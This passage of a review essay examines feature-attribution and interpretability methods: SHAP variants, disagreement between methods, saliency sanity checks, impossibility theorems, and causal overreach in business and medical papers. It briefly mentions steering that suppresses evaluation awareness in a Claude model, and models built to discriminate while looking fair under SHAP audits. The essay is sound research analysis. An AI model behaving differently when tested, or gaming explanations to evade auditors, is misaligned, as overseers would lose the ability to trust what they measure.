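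Orgad and colleagues accept this and call exploratory work imperative. They want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible, which is compatible with waiting several years for a result. The objection applies more strongly to the Google DeepMind team, which is sceptical of long-term projects without milestones. Two weeks may be enough to find a surprising behaviour, but it is very little time to develop a theory. The team says it isn't asking anyone to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks, but argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

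*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that in practice, measuring success by how well researchers can change a model crowds out understanding. This risk is plausible, given how strongly incentives already shape the field. But the Google DeepMind team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows that a measure meant to track understanding can also mislead people.

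### A method can work when its explanation is wrong

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models into three levels, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests.

At the first level, a probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse, which shows only that the activations contain information about refusal. At the second, researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often. This shows that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found the refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model. The third level concerns a single past case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular request it granted. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one before,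 and Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often support a claim at one level with evidence from a lower one.

More data of the same kind may not help, because several explanations can fit it equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet will separate them. Similarly, if every cheerful text in a dataset is about sport, nobody can tell from it whether a pattern in the network represents cheerfulness or sport. Steering with the pattern might work well in either case.

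Heyman and Vandeputte compared the changes that steering makes inside a network with those that a prompt makes. Steering a single layer matched the prompt's effect in that layer less closely than no steering did, but it still made the model more sycophantic. We can therefore learn little from its success about how a prompt makes the model sycophantic.

A company that steers one model on one task can measure the results directly, and as long as the results stay good, it doesn't need the explanation to be correct. The Google DeepMind team similarly says that a very incomplete understanding was enough in the Claude audit.

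The objection matters more when people rely on a method in conditions they haven't tested. The team's own programme depends on doing so, because it studies current models to learn which methods will work on future ones. If nobody understands why steering suppresses test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers have little basis for predicting whether it will work on a more capable successor. In their criteria, Orgad and colleagues address part of this problem by asking researchers to repeat their tests on other models and to check that unrelated abilities survive. Such tests can rule out many wrong explanations, but not those that make the same predictions as the correct one in every setting tried so far.

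## Do explanations describe the model correctly and consistently?

A bank that refuses a loan needs a correct explanation because the applicant gets nothing else, while a company that steers a language model can measure the result instead. Defenders of feature attribution say that the methods compute what their definitions specify. Critics reply that different methods often explain the same prediction differently, and that users can't tell which explanation to trust. Both claims are largely true, partly because people often use one name for several different quantities.

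### Two Shapley values for one feature

A feature's Shapley value depends on how we define its absence. Suppose a model f takes two inputs, a and b, and returns a. In the data, b always equals a, and both average 0. To explain the output when a = b = 1, we compare that output, which is 1, with the average output, which is 0, so there is one point of credit to divide between the features.

The output is 1 whenever a is known, and its average is 0 when neither feature is known. The only doubtful case is when b is known and a is missing. The expected output is then 0 if we draw a independently of b, but 1 if we draw a only from cases where b = 1, because a must also be 1 in those cases.

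| How we draw missing features | Output with only b known | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (ordinary SHAP) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Given the known features (conditional SHAP) | 1 | ½ | ½ |

With conditional draws, whichever feature joins first earns the whole point, so each averages a half.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws, but these are hard to compute, so they used independent draws as an approximation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that SHAP should have been defined with independent draws. Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, but uses only a. Even if b always equals a in the world, anyone can enter a different value for b and the output will stay the same, so b deserves no credit. This argument concerns only the software, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in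 the world.

Some researchers defend conditional draws because they can help auditors find proxies. A lender's model may never see an applicant's race and yet rely on a postcode that predicts it, and conditional SHAP can then give race some credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice a "catch-22" because both versions have serious faults.

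Conditional credits depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model multiplies two unrelated features, p and q, which both average 0, and we explain the case p = q = 1. Each feature gets a credit of ½. If we add an exact copy of q to the list, the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive give p ⅔, and q and its copy ⅙ each. The predictions haven't changed, but p now seems four times as important as q. Two fairness auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model because only one of them listed a redundant feature.

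Ordinary SHAP can test a model on unrealistic inputs because it draws feature values independently. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third column is always the product of the first two, and independent draws break this rule. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so the explanations made the models look fair.

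Ordinary SHAP suits a developer who wants to know whether the software uses a column, while conditional SHAP is better for measuring how much a column reveals about the prediction. An analyst who reports "the Shapley value of income" therefore needs to say which version they used.

### How often methods conflict

Practitioners usually notice this problem when two methods give conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

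Nearly all of them said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable, since LIME returns slopes and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. To see how the measures differ, suppose one explanation ranks income (+), debt (−) and age (+) in that order, and another ranks income (−), age (+) and debt (−).

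| Measure | What it counts | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same sign and position | 0 of 3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2 of 3 |
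| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

They then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model. The other four use gradients:

- The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature.
- SmoothGrad averages that slope over noisy copies of the input.
- Gradient × input multiplies the slope by the feature's value.
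- Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplies it by the distance between them.

For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news text, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored regions of an image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

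On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the plain gradient conflicted with Integrated Gradients. We should expect this, because the first two methods measure slopes and the other two measure contributions to the output.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half of them from universities, and asked which they would rely on. In 33% of cases people cited a method's theory or publication date, in 32% they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME or SHAP suited tabular data. None of these reasons is a test of whether the explanation matches the model. Intuition is an especially poor guide when the model has learned something strange, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

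Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two suggested measuring fidelity to the model. The paper reports that 86% had no principled approach, which is 12 of these 14 people.

In a later survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Together, the respondents had used 16 attribution techniques. About 53% had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were.

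*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That might reduce confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Pictures that ignore the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them, which memorised the false labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map stays the same in these tests, it can't be explaining what the original network learned.

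| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passed |
| GradCAM (uses gradients at the last convolutional layer) | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation (discards negative gradients on the way back) | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM (multiplies the previous two maps) | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient × input | Mixed |

Judging an explanation by eye can easily mislead. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network, the bird in the input image was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so even random gradients produce a map that looks like a bird. However, the signs of the map's values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so comparing signed values reveals a change that a person looking at the map might miss.

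Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People who see a bird's outline highlighted may assume that the network recognised the bird by its outline, when the map shows only where the photograph has edges.

The failures come mainly from methods that modify the gradients as they pass back through the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified changed its explanations when the weights were randomized. Passing this test doesn't show that a method explains the model, because an arbitrary formula applied to the weights would also produce a different picture for every network.

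### The impossibility theorem

An explanation method can depend on the model and still not reveal what someone wants to know about it. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions are about what the model would do if one feature changed by a moderate amount. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can't reliably answer such questions.

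The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

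The feature must vary over a continuous range, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

Now suppose a user adopts any rule for reading the credits, such as "positive means that an increase would help". Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

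specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

Two models can give a feature the same credit even though a small change in that feature moves their outputs in opposite directions. Suppose there is one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. One model is f(x) = 2x. Another rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −2, reaching 2 at x = 1. Completeness requires the credit to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 2 for both models. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. This difference is obvious from the curves, which is an advantage of additive models, but it can't be seen from the credit alone.

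Explanations might be more reliable on real models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each case, they shifted one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the model's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at choosing the better direction to shift the feature and at detecting whether it mattered. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

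Several ways of finding out how a model behaves fall outside the theorem. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly. For a small enough change to the input, the gradient gives the answer. Anyone who can run the model can also test it directly by changing the input and looking at the output. If the output never changes faster than the input, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five random queries would detect at least 92% of cases in which moving one feature by up to 0.05 can shift the output by 0.01. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features, and checking ten jointly would take roughly 20,000.

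The theorem is about mistaken inferences from SHAP's credits, not errors in calculating them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival. That conclusion may be true, but the values can't establish it.

### The same data, a different model

An explanation may also change because the model has changed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied how retraining a model with a different random seed affects rankings of feature importance. They gave a computer-checked proof that, for strongly related features, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, which is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.

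Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, and two equally good models rank them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must match each model and so differ between them, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. If ties are not allowed, no ranking can be both faithful and stable.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose training about 25 models, averaging the importance scores and declaring two features tied when their average scores differ by less than about two standard errors. They report that fewer than 1% of rankings flip with that many models.

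SHAP describes each model correctly, so none of this is a fault in the method. A bank that audits one fixed model can ignore the problem, but a bank that retrains every month might give identical applicants different reasons for a refusal. The averaged ranking would not fully solve this, because it describes 25 models and the bank uses only one of them. More accurate models may not solve it either, since *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models whose predictions agree can still have different attributions.

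Caraker and colleagues misdescribe the earlier theorem when they write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both.

### The choices behind an attribution

Most of these conflicts involve an unstated choice. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey sort these choices into five kinds, though few methods involve all five.

| Choice | Question it settles | Where it matters |
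|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What are we comparing the prediction with? | Integrated Gradients |
| Path | By what route do we get from the reference to the input? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity do we pass back through the network's layers? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for neural networks |

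Two correct explanations of the same prediction can differ solely because they use different reference inputs. For the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a reference of (0, 0) assigns ½ to each feature. With a reference of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from the reference.

Sarpong and Commey turn these choices into a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes an attribution. They illustrate it with SHAP values from a credit-risk model:

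| What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| 1. The model and the output to explain | Boosted decision trees; probability of default for one record |
| 2. What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | 14 columns |
| 3. The baseline or reference data | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4. The value function or perturbation distribution | Independent draws |
| 5. The path or sampling design | Exact calculation for trees |
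| 6. Which mathematical properties hold | Credits sum correctly, unused features get zero, and others |
| 7. Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error |
| 8. Sanity checks | Attributions changed when the model was random |
| 9. Measures of faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known ways the method could fail here | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

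The checklist is a proposal, not an accepted standard, but it would resolve much of the confusion over Shapley values. Under items 3 to 5, the analyst states which version they used and what the credits compare. However, the credit example reports only faithfulness, although item 9 also requires a stability measure. No item covers whether the explanation would survive retraining, even though Caraker and colleagues expect correlated features like the two in item 10 to swap places.

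### When two different answers are both right

The checklist is based on Sarpong and Commey's defence of attribution methods. They argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only if the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution, and that otherwise it reflects differences in those choices.

The same reasoning applies to a case that Sarpong and Commey treat as a failure of the plain gradient that Integrated Gradients repairs. The curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises quickly from 0 and then levels off. At x = 1 its slope is only 0.034, so the plain gradient makes the feature look almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it 0.993, nearly the whole output. A user who understood both methods would see no conflict, because a small change to x would hardly affect the output even though x is responsible for nearly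 all of the difference from 0.

This defence explains much of what Krishna and colleagues found. They ran the sampling methods until extra samples barely changed the results, so sampling error can't account for most of the conflicts. The pairs of methods that agreed on tabular data were also the ones that measured similar things. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the question people use a method to answer from the quantity the method estimates, and find a gap between the two in feature attribution.

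*GRANITE* (2026) holds fewer choices fixed. It fixes the type of question, such as the effect of a single feature on one prediction, but still counts it as disagreement when explanations differ because they fill in missing features or handle interactions differently. The method then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. This helps someone who can't decide between ordinary and conditional SHAP, because the choice makes little difference in those regions.

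The defence is weaker as a description of practice, because users often choose a method before they have settled on a question. It also addresses only the charge that the methods are inconsistent. A method that always correctly answers the question it was designed for can still be useless to someone with a different question.

For a fixed model, several methods do give a stable answer to a stated question:

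| Method | Question | Stable answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient of a smooth model | What would a tiny change do? | Yes |
| Exact SHAP for trees, with independent draws and stated reference data | How do the features share the gap from the average? | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients with a stated baseline | How do the features share the gap from the baseline, along a straight line? | Yes, apart from a small numerical error |
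| Repeated direct queries | What would a change of a given size do? | Yes, with enough queries |
| KernelSHAP with sampling | The same as exact SHAP | Approximately |
| Conditional SHAP | How much does each feature reveal about the prediction? | Only as good as the estimate of how features are related |
| LIME | What is the trend nearby? | Only once the user has fixed what "nearby" means |
| Guided Backpropagation | Unclear | No, since it hardly depends on what the model learned |

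For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using exact SHAP for trees with independent draws by default, and also discussing the conditional version when columns are closely linked.

A new version of Krishna and colleagues' experiment, using Sarpong and Commey's procedure, could settle whether most of the disagreement between methods comes from unstated choices, as the defence claims. Researchers would first make sure that all the methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. They would then match the value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error against a much longer run. If the conflicts disappeared, the critics would have to accept the defence's claim. If large conflicts remained, at least some of the methods would be failing to compute what they are supposed to.

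Researchers need a different test to find out whether the answers are useful. They can take a question that people really ask and compare each method's answer with the model's actual output. Bilodeau and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that SHAP was little better than guessing at predicting whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the model's output. A loan applicant who wants to know this should ask the bank to rerun the model with different numbers.

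## Use of explanations beyond what they were built for

If the bank reruns its model with a higher income, the applicant learns what the model would do. That doesn't reveal whether people with higher incomes are more likely to repay, because the model could be wrong about them. People often miss this kind of limit and draw conclusions that an explanation can't support, even when the explanation is correct. Most of these mistakes are of four kinds:

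| Mistake | What someone knows | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| From model to world | The model predicts that customers with high bills will leave | Customers with high bills do leave |
| From association to cause | Customers with high bills leave more often | Cutting their bills would keep them |
| From one case to all | Age lowered one patient's risk score | Age lowers the score of every similar patient |
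| From a plausible picture to a sound model | A chart of the important features looks sensible | The model is ready to use |

The mistakes can build on each other. A manager who treats a SHAP chart as a list of things to change is assuming that the associations the model learned hold in the world, and then that they are causal.

### Two accurate models with different explanations

Suppose an outcome y equals a feature a, and another feature b has a correlation of 0.99 with a but no effect on y. For instance, a could be how much someone smokes, b how stained their fingers are, and y the damage to their lungs. Each variable is measured in standard deviations from its average.

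One analyst trains a model that predicts y as a, and another trains a model that predicts y as b. The first model is perfect and the second explains 98% of the variance, so both would look excellent. For a person with a = 2 and b = 1.9, ordinary SHAP gives these explanations:

| | Prediction | Credit to a (smoking) | Credit to b (stains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses a | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model that uses b | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |

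Both explanations are correct about their models, but someone who saw only the second might wrongly conclude that removing the stains from smokers' fingers would help them. Conditional SHAP doesn't solve the problem, because it would still give the stains about half the credit in both models.

*Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* describes a similar case with real patients. Its four models were about equally good at separating patients who died from those who survived, but SHAP showed that they treated the same features differently. At most one of the four accounts could correctly describe what makes patients die, and all four may be wrong.

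### What business researchers conclude from SHAP

Wang and colleagues studied how often researchers treat explanations of a model as findings about the world. In one of their examples, a model predicts who will download an app. Researchers can correctly say that the model predicts more downloads among people under more peer pressure, but SHAP values alone don't justify saying that these people download the app more. The two claims are easy to confuse because their wording is so similar. Wang and colleagues cite one paper that used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another that recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

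For the review, researchers searched business, economics and operations research for papers published between 2017 and January 2026. They screened the results until they had 150 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, then searched leading journals separately. After removing duplicates, they had 181 papers. SHAP appeared in 94% of them and LIME in 13%. Of the 181 papers, 97.8% interpreted the explanations as showing how important features were, and 75.4% also interpreted them as showing the direction of each feature's effect.

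In 42.5% of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions about the data-generating process. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. Reviewers at the leading journals may catch the mistake, or the researchers who publish there may be more careful.

Wang and colleagues coded the papers by hand and with a language model, GPT-5.2, and reread those on which the two disagreed. They counted only papers that also derived advice for managers from the explanations, and they excluded any that warned that the interpretation applied only to the model. But the claim itself could be as mild as "X is associated with higher Y", which does not mention causes. The sample was not random, so the 42.5% is better evidence that the practice is widespread than of its exact frequency.

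### How often SHAP matches the data

This practice would do little harm if explanations of accurate models nearly always matched the data-generating process. To find out whether they do, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets for which they knew the true process. They varied four things, with three settings for each:

- the number of features (10, 20 or 30)
- the number of squared terms (0, 5 or 10)
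- the number of interactions between features (0, 5 or 10)
- the correlation between one pair of features (0, 0.5 or 1).

They trained several kinds of model on each dataset and explained the best one, using two measures to compare the explanation with the truth.

Direction alignment measures how often the explanation changes in the right direction. For SHAP, the researchers move one feature up or down by one to three standard deviations, then recompute its SHAP value and the true outcome. The two match if both rise, both fall, or both barely change. The score is the share of matches, so 0.5 is close to guessing. For LIME, the researchers use the sign of the coefficient and a much smaller change to the feature.

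Strength alignment compares two rankings of the features by importance, one from the trained model and one from the true process. With p features, and dⱼ as the difference between feature j's two ranks, it is

strength = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (p(p² − 1))

Identical rankings score 1. With five features, swapping the top two lowers the score to 0.9, and swapping the first and last lowers it to −0.6.

Both methods did well on average, and SHAP recovered directions better than LIME did, but both did badly on some datasets. SHAP's strength score fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases, which means that it ranked some features far from their true positions. LIME's direction score also fell to about 0.5, which is hardly better than chance. A researcher with real data can't tell from the explanation whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

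When Wang and colleagues trained models of varying accuracy on the same data, each additional five percentage points of accuracy raised SHAP's direction score by about 0.10. A model that predicts badly has not learned the true process, so explaining it can't reveal that process.

High accuracy was still not enough, for the reason the smoking example illustrates. Wang and colleagues took ten of the best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of each other in accuracy, and ranked each model's features by SHAP. In one dataset, the same feature came first for one model and eleventh out of 20 for another. Such large differences were unusual. On average, a feature's rank varied across the ten models by about 10% of the number of features.

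Of the data properties varied in the simulations, correlation between features lowered the scores most. When two features carry the same information, a model can use either one and predict equally well, so chance or the choice of algorithm may determine which one appears important. At a correlation of 1, one feature was an exact copy of the other, so the data could not show which of them mattered. Squared terms and interactions also lowered the scores, but by less. The simulations had only one correlated pair, whereas business data often have many, so the problem could easily be worse in practice.

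### Agreement between models as a warning

Researchers can't compare an explanation with the true process when they don't know that process, but they can compare it with explanations of other accurate models. If many models in the Rashomon set rank the features differently, the data have not settled which features matter. Wang and colleagues tested whether this works as a warning. They measured how similar the ten models' feature rankings were, and separately how often the models made the same predictions. They then correlated each kind of agreement with the two alignment scores across the datasets:

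| Method | Kind of agreement | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with strength score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When the models' explanations disagree, an analyst has good reason to distrust the ranking of features, but much weaker reason to distrust their direction. Agreement between explanations had a correlation of 0.33 with SHAP's direction scores, which accounts for only about a tenth of their variation, and agreement between predictions did just as well. The SHAP direction scores therefore do not support Wang and colleagues' description of agreement between explanations as consistently the more informative of the two.

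Agreement between explanations of different models can't prove that they are right about causes. If a dataset on lung damage recorded stained fingers but not smoking, every accurate model would have to use the stains. The explanations would all show the stains as important, even though stains don't damage the lungs.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how well averaging the ten explanations gets around the problem for SHAP. The main text reports that averaging improved the direction scores, while the appendix reports that it made them significantly worse. Both report that it did not eliminate the bad cases.

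### SHAP in medical papers

Medical researchers use SHAP heavily, and its results are easy to mistake for facts about a disease. *Prediction of recovery from multiple organ dysfunction syndrome in pediatric sepsis patients* describes computing SHAP values to find the features most relevant to the model's predictions "and thereby determine risk factors". The values can show which features the model relied on, but they don't establish that those features are risk factors in patients.

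Inferring cause from association is more dangerous in medicine because doctors and patients act on the conclusion. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* discusses models that predict cancer from people's habits. A habit can have a high SHAP value because it is a proxy for something nobody can change, in which case changing the habit would not lower the risk. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, which defends the use of machine learning to explore medical data, notes that people frequently overlook the distinction between association and cause. Authors may describe a model's important features as causes of disease without realizing it.

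These papers show that the mistake occurs but not how common it is. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) come closest to a count in *CLE-SH*. They searched the medical database PubMed for papers published in the first week of April 2024 that combined machine learning with SHAP. They found 38 and could read 33.

Most of these papers used SHAP superficially. Twenty-eight of the 33 included a summary plot, which ranks the features and shows the spread of their SHAP values. But 27 had no dependence plot, which shows how a feature's SHAP value changes with the feature's value. Many papers displayed only the top features. Among those, 15% used a feature selection method to decide how many to show, and most chose a number such as 10, 15 or 20 without giving a reason. Only one paper applied statistics to its SHAP values, and it did not use them to validate those values.

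Kim and colleagues did not count causal claims or claims about the data-generating process, so their figures can't be compared with the 42.5% for business research. One week of papers is also a small sample. They found a lack of care, which makes readers more likely to accept an accidental ranking as a medical finding.

Their remedy is a software package that runs statistical tests on SHAP values and reports the results in plain sentences. It can test, for example, whether a feature's SHAP values differ between men and women. This would replace arbitrary cut-offs with a rule. However, the tests take the trained model as given, so a small p-value is evidence of a pattern in that model's explanations. The package might therefore encourage the error that worries other medical researchers, because a doctor could easily mistake the p-value for evidence about the disease.

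### From one case to all cases

People tend to generalise from a local explanation to other cases. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant aged 32 with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank rejects her and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34 with $14,000.

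She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good. She may also assume that the bank gives similar people the same advice. The counterfactual guarantees none of this, because it shows only that one particular set of values would have led to approval. A complex model such as a random forest might reject her again if she saved more than that amount or was a year older.

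SHAP can mislead a doctor in a similar way. Günther and colleagues give the example of a 43-year-old whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a model that predicts heart disease. A doctor might assume that age has a similar SHAP value for other patients of about 43, which is true only if the model is stable in that region. A dependence plot of many patients would show whether it is. But if the plot slopes upwards, the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if they were older, which can be false even when the plot is perfectly smooth.

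A small model shows why. Let a be age, measured from its average, and let b be 1 for patients with chest pain during exercise and −1 for those without. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and that chest pain is unrelated to age. The model is

f = 3a − 4ab

Ordinary SHAP gives age a credit of 3a − 2ab and chest pain a credit of −2ab. For patients with chest pain, b = 1, so:

| | Credit to age | Credit to chest pain | Prediction |
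|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| a = 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 |

Among these patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age while the predicted risk falls. The risk falls because the SHAP value for chest pain drops by more than the value for age rises, and the plot for age doesn't show that drop. In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value doesn't depend on the other features, so its plot does show how the prediction changes with that feature.

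People also read too much into explanations of very simple models. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of a logistic regression or a decision tree. Each person saw the model's structure, a map of its decisions, a counterfactual and a chart of feature importance. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it supported and one about something it left unspecified. A counterfactual, for example, lists features to change but does not show how important those features are.

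People found the feature importance charts and decision maps easiest to understand, but were also most likely to read too much into them. Those who did were more confident than those who recognised the limits. The explanations were faithful to the models, so better algorithms would not have prevented these errors, and making an explanation clearer may even encourage them.

### From a convincing chart to a sound model

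Data scientists can check a model in ways that a loan applicant can't, so they might be expected to do better. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori et al., 2020) is the founding study of how data scientists use these tools. The team first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise and watched 11 other data scientists attempt it.

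The exercise used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants worked with an additive model and five with SHAP explanations of a black-box model. All received a tutorial, a notebook with the data and questions that pointed towards the problems.

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age was 38 for 10% of high earners, causing a spike in the predictions | 4 of 11 |
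| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate values | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours were in four broad bands (0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90) | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug | A question asked for improvements based on 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

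Participants found about 2.5 problems each, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The two problems that most participants found required almost no chart reading. Participants succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts to find the four faults in the features themselves. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

Some participants noticed the evidence and explained it away. One who was using the additive model saw that an age of 38 had the largest positive effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Readable models therefore don't prevent the mistake. Others trusted the tools for being popular and publicly available, or because they had never seen charts of a model before. One person who had not fully understood SHAP values assumed that there must be a good reason for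 showing them. Two participants instead stopped relying on the tools because the charts did not explain enough.

A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience then tested these findings on a larger scale. For about half of them, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations, and they rated the model just as ready to deploy. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. Many relied on intuition or made up a story to fit the chart.

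When Kaur and colleagues asked respondents what the score axis meant, only 5.6% described it accurately for explanations of single predictions, and only 1.9% did for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand it at all. People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the names were wrong.

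Experience helped a little. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But experience correlated only weakly with doubts about the explanations (−0.17) and the model (−0.27).

The study is limited as evidence against the tools. Every participant used one, so the results can't show whether the charts made people worse at finding problems or just failed to help. Participants also had a single session with unfamiliar data, and might have been more careful with a model of their own. The study is still good evidence that a tutorial and a well-known package are not enough for competent use.

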